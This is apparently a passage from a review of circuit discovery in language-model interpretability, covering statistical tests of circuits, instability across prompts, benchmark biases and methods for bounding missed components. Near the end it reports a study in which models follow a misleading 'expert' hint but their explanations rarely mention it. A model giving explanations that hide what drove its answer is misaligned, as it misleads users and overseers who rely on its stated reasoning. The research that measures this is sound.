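*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned similar criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two came from transformers built with Tracr, which compiles a short program into a transformer's weights, so the circuits are known by construction. The other four came from trained models: the indirect object circuit, an induction circuit, one for completing Python documentation, and one for the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 Small completes a year.

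In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on 40–60% of examples. In the independence test, the researchers remove the circuit and check whether the remainder's performance is statistically related to the full model's. If it is, the remainder holds information relevant to the task. In the minimality test, removing a connection from the circuit should have a larger effect than removing a random connection that the researchers have added to it.

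| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The independence column is the most relevant to missed components. Three of the four circuits from trained models failed that test. The fourth, induction, passed, but it came from a toy transformer. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because it means only that the test detected no relation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test misses one.

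The equivalence test is very strict because it counts how often the circuit falls short of the model, not by how much. A circuit that was always 1% worse than the model would fail, so the indirect object circuit, at 87%, was unlikely to pass.

Two of the three circuits that left out information also contained unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues removed about half of the connections from the Greater-Than circuit and about a fifth from the indirect object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. This is consistent with the original finding that all 26 heads in the indirect object circuit matter. A head can matter even if some of its connections don't, and the original test could first remove other heads that would have compensated for its loss.

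The indirect object and Greater-Than circuits still reproduced the model's behavior better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so they are not arbitrary.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A faithful circuit may be one of many. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, few enough to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each could be read as a sequence of logic gates in an average of 536 ways.

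Some of the 85 perfect circuits probably differ only by a harmless connection, so they are not evidence of 85 separate mechanisms. But a search that stopped at the first one would not have revealed the other 84.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit-and-interpretation pairs from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on more logic gates at once lowered the number, up to about four gates. Spare capacity therefore seems to increase the number of possible pairs, and a language model that has to perform thousands of tasks may have less spare capacity for each. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem could be smaller in large models, but argue that somebody has to demonstrate this.

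Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) looked for the same thing in language models. The models had to copy a token from an earlier, identical sequence of random words, and the researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data. They ran ACDC, the search that removes connections one at a time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Three runs per model on each of four frequency bands and a mixed control gave 75 circuits.

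Circuits from different bands contained different connections, and rare words gave larger circuits, but these differences do not show that the models process rare words differently. Connections found in only one band also helped on the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs within one band also gave different circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference.

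Each of the 75 circuits is therefore an incomplete list of connections, because other runs found useful connections that it lacks. It may still be a good description of how the model copies, so the missing connections are less of a problem for a researcher who wants to describe the mechanism than for one who wants to disable it by cutting the listed connections.

### How circuits change with prompts and settings

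Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much a circuit depends on the particular prompts used to find it. They resampled the prompts 100 times with replacement and searched for a circuit each time, using gradient-based methods on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average overlap between two circuits was 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The overlap was 0.79 with newly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts, although one of the three tasks had no paraphrases. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

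Part of the variation is in the model itself. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small and found that the effect's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its average. The gradient estimates were noisier, with standard deviations that often exceeded the average. With this much variation, a connection near the cutoff can easily fall on either side of it.

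Changing the settings had larger effects. Two circuits for the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, found using different replacement activations and different ways of combining scores across prompts, shared three of their 35 distinct connections, an overlap of 0.086. Their difference in size explains part of this low overlap. One circuit had 10 connections and the other 28, so the overlap could not have exceeded 0.36.

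Many of the circuits in this study also matched the full model poorly. Those from the redrawn prompts gave a different output from the full model on 44% of prompts on average. On indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuits had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on 69–82% of prompts. Bad circuits can be expected to vary, and larger, more faithful ones might be more stable. The results are better evidence against publishing a circuit from one run with one set of default settings than against circuits in general.

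### Heads, neurons and features give different pictures

The choice of unit can matter as much as the choice of prompts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks with circuits made of single neurons, on six tasks and five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10% of components with the highest gradient-based scores. The task's circuit consisted of the components kept on at least half of the prompts.

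When circuits were made of heads and blocks, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each prompt's own circuit, compared with 3.9% when they were made of neurons. But the neuron circuits were more specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's neuron circuit lowered accuracy on that task by 29.4 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did, compared with 0.7 points for circuits of heads and blocks.

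The circuits of heads and blocks look stable partly because they contain much the same MLP blocks whatever the task. In the two Gemma-2 models, 93.5% and 98.5% of the selected components were MLP blocks. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads, so its top 10% is about 23 components, and the blocks can fill nearly all of them. A task-specific head would have to outrank a whole MLP block to be included. The hand-made circuit for indirect objects has the opposite bias because it contains only heads.

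Requiring components to recur across prompts also excludes some that matter on individual prompts. Suppose every prompt relies on 20 neurons, of which 2 are always the same and 18 vary. The published circuit would contain only the 2, although 20 matter each time. Li and Subramani found signs of this. Ablating neurons that recurred on at least half of the prompts did about 51 points more damage than ablating random neurons. When they required neurons to recur on 85% of prompts, the extra damage fell to between 5 and 19 points, because hardly any neurons were left.

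Learned features did not solve the problem in Gemma-2-2B, the only model where Li and Subramani tested them. Feature circuits there were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

Feature circuits also have an omission built into their units. A sparse autoencoder never reproduces a layer's activation exactly, so:

activation = sum of the learned features + error term

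The error term is the part of the model's activations that the features don't capture, and nobody knows what it represents. If researchers leave it in place when they run a feature circuit, the circuit's measured performance includes computation they haven't identified. If they remove it, they may damage the behaviour even if they chose the right features. Giving the error term a node in the circuit at least shows how much of the behaviour depends on it, but a diagram that includes only the named features will look more complete than it is.

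### Cutoffs, and tests that fill in the gaps

No natural cutoff separates the components in a circuit from the rest. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried eleven thresholds for removing a connection and chose one per model by weighing the circuit's size against its faithfulness. This choice largely determined how many connections the circuit had, but the broad conclusion was robust to it. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed the circuit's size by a factor of about two to three, and changed how well circuits transferred between frequency bands by at most 5.5 percentage points.

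If a method scores each connection separately, its top k connections can also include one into a component but none out of it. They may leave out a connection that joins two high-scoring parts because its own score is modest. At the same circuit size, the gradient ranking recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy in the larger models, compared with 79–99% for ACDC.

The usual way of testing a circuit can hide such omissions. Many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. If the search selected 1 of a head's 50 outgoing connections, the test also includes the 49 that the search left out. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation, and found that it raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

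### A search designed for consistency

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, proposed a screen that aims to give the same circuit however the researcher words the prompts. It needs no contrasting prompts:

1. Write several paraphrases of each prompt, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights on each one, and average over the paraphrases.
2. Group the components by layer and type, for example all the attention heads in layer 5. Within each group, use singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, and keep the directions that account for 95% of the gradients' total squared size.
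3. Multiply two numbers to score each component. One measures how consistently the group's gradients point the same way across prompts, and the other how large a share of the main directions lies in that component's weights.

On twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, the method did about as well as the gradient-based patching methods or better. But a stable ranking will repeat any omissions, and increasing consistency can reduce completeness. Averaging over paraphrases treats their differences as noise, so a head that the model needs for only one wording would lose most of its score. For attention heads, the method also uses only the weights that determine what a head writes, not those that determine where it attends.

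### Published circuits as an answer key

The top ten heads in the spectral method's ranking for indirect objects all belonged to the circuit that researchers had found by hand, which is part of the evidence for the method. Comparisons with circuits found by hand are common, and researchers also used them to evaluate ACDC and edge attribution patching.

If the full list of 26 heads is the answer key, ten correct heads give a recall of at most 38%, so perfect precision at the top is little evidence that the ranking is complete. A larger problem is that the answer key itself has errors. Suppose 30 connections matter for a behaviour, and the published circuit lists 20 of them plus 10 that don't matter. Scored against that circuit, a method that finds exactly the right 30 gets a precision and a recall of 67%, while a method that repeats the published circuit, mistakes included, gets 100% on both.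 The circuits that Shi and colleagues tested had served as benchmarks of this kind, and at least two of them seem both to omit connections that matter and to include ones that don't.

The designers of a compiled model know its whole circuit, so a researcher can compute true recall and name every component that a screen missed. But a compiled model contains only what its designers wrote, so it usually lacks the backups and overlapping functions that cause many of the misses in trained models. A screen with perfect recall on a compiled model may therefore do much worse on GPT-2. The small transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained to follow two rules are a useful compromise, because their mechanisms came from training but ablation had established in advance which groups of components each rule needed.

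The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, mostly scores circuits instead by how well they reproduce the behaviour of ordinary trained models. A method can therefore do better than the published circuits without losing marks. But a faithfulness score doesn't identify missing components, and a circuit that omits every backup component can still score perfectly. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, a version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients has the best average score on MIB. The same method recovered 2–15% of accuracy on their copying task, so a good average on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a good result on a new task.

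### An agent repeats six circuit analyses

The same difficulty affects AI systems that do interpretability research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and had it repeat six published analyses. The agent received the components of each circuit and 20 prompts. For each component, it proposed hypotheses, ran patching experiments, looked at attention patterns and described the component's role, using 14 tool calls on average. GPT-5 then judged which published descriptions each answer matched.

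The agent did fairly well, but some of the mismatches seemed to come from flaws in the published descriptions. One paper had labelled head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. In a circuit for tracking which object is in which box, several heads in a large group labelled "value fetchers" also didn't consistently behave as described. The researchers conclude that human explanations can be subjective or incomplete, and that an agent may score lower for giving a more accurate answer.

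These are errors in the labels, not missing components. The agent started from the published list, so it could not find a head that the original researchers had overlooked. The list can also shrink when it is reused. For indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, the agent's task covered 18 heads in six groups, which is the size of the original circuit without its eight backup heads.

Agreement with the published answer may also reflect memory. Claude could recite the components of the indirect object circuit and their roles without running any experiments. When Haklay and colleagues replaced part of the experimental results with scrambled ones, the agent's accuracy fell sharply only once the scrambled share exceeded 70%. The agent did use the evidence, but it may also have relied partly on memory. An omission in a famous circuit could therefore persist, because later systems learn the circuit from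 the literature and get credit for reproducing it.

### When an incomplete circuit is good enough

A researcher could reply that no explanation includes everything and that a circuit is a summary. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar pragmatic position, that an explanation needs to predict and control behaviour but doesn't have to be the only valid one. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions but posit different underlying entities, without regarding either as a failure.

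The indirect object circuit has passed one test of this sort. According to the circuit, the model finds the answer by detecting which name appears twice. Wang and colleagues reasoned that repeating the other name as well should cause errors, so they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day." The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit, and they could not fully explain what the heads did on the new sentences. Still, a circuit that fails strict tests of completeness led to a correct prediction about inputs outside the set used to find it.

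This defence works for claims about what a circuit does. "These heads copy the name, and they account for most of the score" can be true whatever else the model contains. The defence doesn't work for claims about the rest of the model, such as the claim that no other component contributes, that two tasks use different mechanisms because their circuits differ, or that removing the listed components will remove the behaviour.

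## How can a researcher find out what a screen left out?

To support a claim about the components a screen rejected, a researcher needs evidence from those components. The simplest way to get it is to pick some of them at random and test each one exactly as if it were a candidate.

### Testing a random sample of rejects

Suppose a researcher decides in advance how large an effect has to be to matter, tests 300 random rejects, and finds none above that threshold. If a share q of all the rejects were above it, the chance of missing them every time would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the 95% upper bound:

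q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If a researcher tests 300 randomly chosen rejects and finds none above the threshold, then at most about 1% of all the rejects are likely to be above it (roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). If the screen rejected 10,000 components, it could still have missed about 100.

In the earlier example, the researcher found 28 important components and missed 12 among 9,900 rejects. Testing 300 of these rejects at random would have a 69% chance of finding none of the 12. If it found none, the researcher could conclude only that the screen missed at most about 98 components, so its recall was at least 28 out of 126, or 22%. Lowering the limit from 98 to 12 would take about 2,200 tests.

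Random sampling is least useful for ruling out one large missed effect. If only one reject matters, the researcher has to test 95% of the rejects to have a 95% chance of finding it. In the astronomy study, that would mean ablating 121 of the 127 untested heads, so the researchers might as well ablate them all.

If the sample does contain important components, their share gives a rough estimate of how many the screen missed. Finding 3 in 300 suggests about 100 among the 9,900 rejects, although the 95% interval runs from about 20 to 290. The three are also worth studying, because whatever made the screen underrate them may apply to the others.

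A researcher can also test more of the components just below the cutoff, where a fairly good screen would leave most of its misses. If the screen used gradient estimates, the researcher can use the Hessian reliability score described earlier to choose other rejects to check. The researcher should still test some components at the bottom of the ranking, because a badly misjudged component could be anywhere in it.

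### Patching many components at once

Testing one reject gives information about only that reject. Kramár and colleagues designed a diagnostic that gets information about every component from each run, and used it to bound the largest effect that AtP* could have missed:

1. Form a random subset by including each component with a small probability p, such as 1%.
2. Patch the whole subset at once and record the change in the loss.
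3. Repeat this many times with new subsets. If there are many prompt pairs, pick one at random each time.
4. For each component, take the average result for the subsets that contained it and subtract the average for those that didn't. The difference is an estimate of the component's own effect.
5. Find the smallest effect size θ that the data rule out for every component outside the top 1,024.

The last step uses a t-test for each component:

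t = (θ − size of the difference in step 4) / standard error of that difference

A researcher usually starts a test by assuming that there is no effect, but here the starting assumption is that the component has an effect of at least θ. A large t is evidence against that assumption. The bound has to hold for every component, so the component with the weakest evidence determines the bound.

Suppose there are a million components, 10,000 runs and p = 1%. Each component appears in about 100 subsets. If the results vary between subsets with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of each difference is about 0.1. For a component with a measured difference of 0.05, the 95% bound is about 0.22. But even if none of the million components has an effect, the largest measured difference will be about 0.5 by chance, which raises the overall bound to about 0.67. Halving that bound would take 40,000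 runs, still far fewer than a million separate tests.

Kramár and colleagues ran the diagnostic on one prompt pair where AtP* had missed a component with a large effect. The bound reached that component's true effect fairly early. On a set of prompt pairs where AtP* had missed nothing large, the bound kept falling as they added runs. For that set, the diagnostic also took much less computation than testing the top 1,024 components on every pair.

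### When effects don't add up

The diagnostic assumes that patching a subset has roughly the same effect as the sum of patching its members separately. Kramár and colleagues worked out what happens if pairs of components interact, meaning that patching both has a larger or smaller effect than the sum:

expected estimate = true effect + p × (sum of the component's interactions with all the others)

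A small p therefore keeps the error small. They used 1% or 3% after finding that larger values consistently did worse.

Even at 1%, the error can be serious if a component interacts with many others. Suppose patching a component raises the loss by 1, but has no effect once any of 200 other components has been patched. Only 13% of the subsets that contain this component will leave out all 200 others (0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.13), so its estimated effect is 0.13 instead of 1. More runs would reduce the uncertainty around 0.13 without moving the estimate closer to 1, so the bound could end up well below the true effect.

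Redundancy causes a different problem. Neither input to an OR gate has an effect on its own, so a bound close to zero is correct for each, but patching both might raise the loss by 1. The diagnostic could detect the pair only from random subsets that contain both. At p = 1%, only one in a hundred of the subsets that contain the first component also contains the second, so each component gets an estimate of 0.01, which is too small to notice.

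The bound for a set of prompts applies to a component's average effect, so opposite effects on different prompts can cancel out. Kramár and colleagues found that this often happened. They also saw a few components that responded only to one particular name, and averaging over many names makes these look unimportant.

### Correcting estimates with a few exact tests

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang and colleagues use a sample of exact tests to estimate how wrong the screen is. Their method, Guided-AP, published in October 2026, works as follows for one prompt and one layer of neurons, with a budget of 256 tests:

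1. Estimate every neuron's effect by attribution patching.
2. Rank the neurons by the size of the estimate and divide the ranking into eight equal groups. Patch eight random neurons from each group, 64 in all.
3. For each of the 64, subtract the estimate from the true effect, and take the median of these errors.
4. Add this median to the estimate of every untested neuron.
5. Spend the other 192 tests on the neurons with the largest estimates.

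This works when most of the errors have the same sign. If attribution patching underestimates most neurons' effects by about 0.01, adding 0.01 to every estimate brings most of them closer to the truth.

With the same computing time, Guided-AP had a lower average error than testing only the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, the reduction was 17–26% on three tasks: indirect objects, facts, and subject-verb agreement. In two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, it was 11–24%.

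They also tried calculating the correction from the neurons with the largest estimates instead of a representative sample. The average errors in Gemma-2-9B, relative to testing the largest estimates without any correction, were:

| Task | Correction from the largest estimates | Guided-AP |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 1.93 | 0.83 |
| Facts | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Agreement | 1.80 | 0.81 |

Using the errors measured on top-ranked neurons to correct the estimates for untested neurons almost doubled the average error on two tasks. The correction made the estimates worse in eight of the nine combinations of three models and three tasks. Verifying candidates is therefore a poor guide to how accurate the screen is for the components it rejected.

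Guided-AP did not find more of the important neurons. Both methods found nearly all of the ten with the largest effects, so there was little room for improvement. The correction would also do little to reveal a missed neuron, because it adds the same amount to every untested estimate. If a neuron had a true effect of 1 and an estimate of 0, the correction would raise its estimate to 0.01, along with those of thousands of others. A researcher would find it only if it were one of the 64 random neurons. If none of those 64 has a large effect, about 650 of the layer's 14,336 neurons could still have one.

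Another version of Guided-AP corrects a head's average effect over many prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on calibration prompts, calculated each measured head's average error, and added it to that head's average estimate on new prompts. This lowered the error on factual questions by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, without any exact measurements on the new prompts.

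The correction did not clearly improve recall here either, and on indirect objects in Qwen2.5-7B it raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues had measured the heads with the largest estimates for each prompt. Many heads were therefore measured only on prompts where their estimates were unusually large, and their errors there may not be typical. On factual questions, the measurements covered only 13–18% of the heads. A head with a small estimate on every prompt would never be measured, so its estimate would stay wrong.

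### Why candidates need fresh data

Choosing components by their measured effects also biases any later test that uses the same data. Suppose 1,000 heads have no true effect, but noise gives their measured effects a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest measured effect will be about 0.32 on average, or 3.2 standard deviations above zero. A researcher who tested that head as if it were the only one would get a p-value of about 0.0006, even though its expected effect on new prompts is zero.

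Selection also exaggerates real effects. If a head has a true effect of 0.2 and the noise is the same, a cutoff of 0.3 will exclude it 84% of the time. When it passes, its measured effect will average 0.35.

A stricter significance threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. If the usual 5% threshold is divided by 1,000 tests, a head's measured effect must be about 3.9 standard deviations above zero to pass. A head with a true effect of 3 standard deviations would pass only 19% of the time, compared with 91% under the ordinary threshold. If the researcher instead picks ten heads on one set of prompts and tests them on another, the correction only has to cover ten tests, but each set contains fewer prompts.

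*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) studies a related problem, how to find descriptions of the inputs on which a language model makes mistakes, and measures how much fresh data helps. Its method compares real descriptions with decoys. To measure how often this produces false findings, the researchers shuffled the model's errors so that any remaining pattern was due to chance. With 100 decoys, the search found at least one false pattern 22.6% of the time on questions about long documents. Requiring the pattern to hold on fresh data lowered this to 8.4%. With 1,000 decoys, the rate was 9.8% without this requirement and 3.7% with it.

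*Certified Circuits* (2026) applies a similar principle to circuits. The method repeatedly deletes random examples from a dataset, searches for a circuit in what remains, and counts how often each component appears. It uses one set of runs to propose a decision about each component and an independent set to test it, correcting for the number of components. It marks a component as undecided when the evidence is too weak, which is more informative than leaving it out without saying so. But both sets of runs draw on the same original examples, so they can't show whether the circuit would hold on different prompts.

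### An audit of head ablation

Fresh data doesn't help if the ablation code removes the wrong thing. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compares the faulty ablation described earlier with a correct one. The faulty version acts after the attention layer has mixed its heads' outputs, while the correct version zeroes a head's output before the mixing. It applied both to every head in GPT-2 Small, on completing repeated sequences such as "fig lamp nine rope. fig lamp nine".

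The effects measured by the two methods correlated at only 0.057, and the methods shared none of their top five heads. The faulty code came from an existing project. Anyone who used it to rank the heads would have missed all five of the right ones, despite testing every head. Testing on new prompts might well have produced the same wrong answer, because the faulty ablation has real effects of its own.

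The audit measured behaviour by the logarithm of the probability of the right answer, which can change even when accuracy does not. GPT-2 Small got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so an ablation could make it much less confident without changing many answers. On an addition task it got 0%. No ablation can lower accuracy below zero, so testing random rejects by accuracy would make every reject on that task appear unimportant.

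With the correct method, the audit selected the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying examples and tested them on 100 others. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log probability by 0.412 on average. For comparison, the audit drew 1,000 random groups of five heads, and another 1,000 groups with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected group. The average effect was 0.029 for the first set and 0.051 for the second, and no group in either set had an average effect as large as that of the selected heads.

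These heads clearly matter for copying, but they may matter just as much for other tasks. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on addition by 0.139, compared with 0.011 for random heads, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). In a larger run with 500 examples, the excess fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274).

Researchers use matched controls mainly to show that the selected components are special. In a study that uses a screen, most random controls are components the screen rejected, so ablating them individually also tests for false negatives. Reporting only the average effect can hide these. If one of 100 controls has an effect of 1 and the others have none, the average is 0.01. Researchers could also report the largest effect without running any more ablations.

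*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) reports such a control. In Qwen3-1.7B, the top 24 of 476 components had 2.85 times as much effect as random components of the same type from the same layers. When Eftekharizadeh measured the effect over the whole sequence instead, the ratio fell to 1.28, and one random component alone reproduced 104% of the full effect. That component may simply be important for producing text in general, but the original ranking did not reveal its importance.

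### Choosing where to intervene

Eftekharizadeh's main experiment illustrates a dilemma in choosing a site, the layer and position where a researcher intervenes. Eftekharizadeh tested whether models that use a misleading hint to answer a question use it again when they explain the answer. The hint was a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. It made three models 64–68 percentage points more likely to give that answer, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh wanted to edit the model's representation of the hint to see whether the explanation changed, but first had to choose a layer.

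One option is to choose the layer where the hint is easiest to read. This selected layer 3 in Qwen3-1.7B and layer 2 in Llama-3.2-3B, where a linear model could recover almost everything about which option the hint named (R² of about 0.95). The hint is easy to read in early layers because the model has barely processed its words yet, so being readable there is weak evidence that the model uses it there. Erasing the information had no measurable effect in Qwen3-1.7B. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing it changed next-token probabilities by only 0.28% as much as changing the hint itself did, and erasing a direction fitted to scrambled labels produced 61–76% of that effect.

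The other option is to try every layer and choose the one where the edit has the largest effect. But among 32 layers with no true effect, the largest measured effect will be about 2.1 standard deviations above zero by chance, so testing that layer on the same data would be biased. Eftekharizadeh avoided this by fixing the layer before looking at any intervention results. The hint might still affect explanations through a layer the study never tested, which the study accepted as a limitation, so a negative result means only that an effect was "not established".

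A researcher can solve part of the problem by choosing the layer based on its effect on one set of questions and testing it on another. In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the hint had a statistically significant effect of 0.0018 on the questions used to finalise the design, but the effect on the test questions was −0.0006 and not significant.

However, some layers may be sensitive to any edit, and a large effect there would reappear on new questions. The researcher should therefore choose the layer where the real edit's effect most exceeds that of a control edit, such as one fitted to scrambled labels. The two edits also need to be about the same size. One test in Llama-3.2-1B passed Eftekharizadeh's criterion, but the real edits were about 3 times as large as those in one control and about 12 times as large as those in the other, which could explain the difference in effect.

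Most models have only a few dozen layers, so researchers can often test every layer instead of choosing some, correct for the number of tests and report all the results.

### What to report

Readers can judge what a screen may have missed only if researchers describe it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue for a broader rule: papers that make causal claims should state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence supports the claim. They make five requests:

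1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is about a cause or only an association.
2. Name the method that is supposed to establish the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing them.
4. For each main assumption, test it, show how the results change if it is wrong, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

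Activation patching assumes that the chosen components account for every causal pathway, that patching doesn't activate a dormant parallel pathway, and that the measure captures the behaviour of interest. A screen puts the first assumption in doubt, because the researcher hasn't tested most of the components that could provide another pathway.

Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of these assumptions. They chose the papers deliberately and one person did the coding, so this doesn't measure how common the problem is. They also report finding no such section in another 30 papers, but the two people who coded those saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they were very unlikely to find a section in the main text.

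One of their examples is also a little unfair. They criticise "Interpretability in the Wild" for never stating that its circuit for indirect objects includes every pathway. But the paper tested the circuit for completeness and reported that it failed the hardest test, which is more useful than listing completeness as an assumption.

The most useful details to report about a screen are the full pool of components, the ranking measure, the cutoff, how many rejects were tested, how they were chosen, and the largest effect among them. A report might read: "We ranked 14,336 neurons by attribution patching and patched the top 256. We also patched 300 random neurons from the rest. None had an effect above 0.05, so up to about 140 untested neurons could still exceed it. We did not test for redundancy." If a sparse probe was used to choose the candidates, the report should also include how much the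 list changes when the researcher resamples the training examples.

Lin and Liu expect some researchers to object that interpretability is engineering and needs no theory of causal evidence. They reply that their rule applies only to papers that use causal language. They answer the objection that it is too early for formal standards by saying that researchers can state the assumptions of their own experiments without adopting any particular theory. They worry more that authors will copy standard paragraphs, and suggest that reviewers look for specific assumptions and ways to test them.

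Testing rejected candidates takes more work than reporting how many candidates were tested, but for neurons even the tests can be quick. At the speeds that Zhang and colleagues measured, 300 tests would take 1–2 seconds per prompt on Gemma-2-9B and 3–6 seconds on Qwen3-32B, which ran on four GPUs. Testing 100 prompts on Gemma-2-9B would therefore take two or three minutes. Bounding the largest missed effect in a model with billions of components takes much longer. Kramár and colleagues consider it reasonable to skip their diagnostic when false negatives aren't a big concern, for example when a researcher needs only a few components that affect the behaviour. Skipping it is harder to justify when the researcher wants to claim that nothing else matters.
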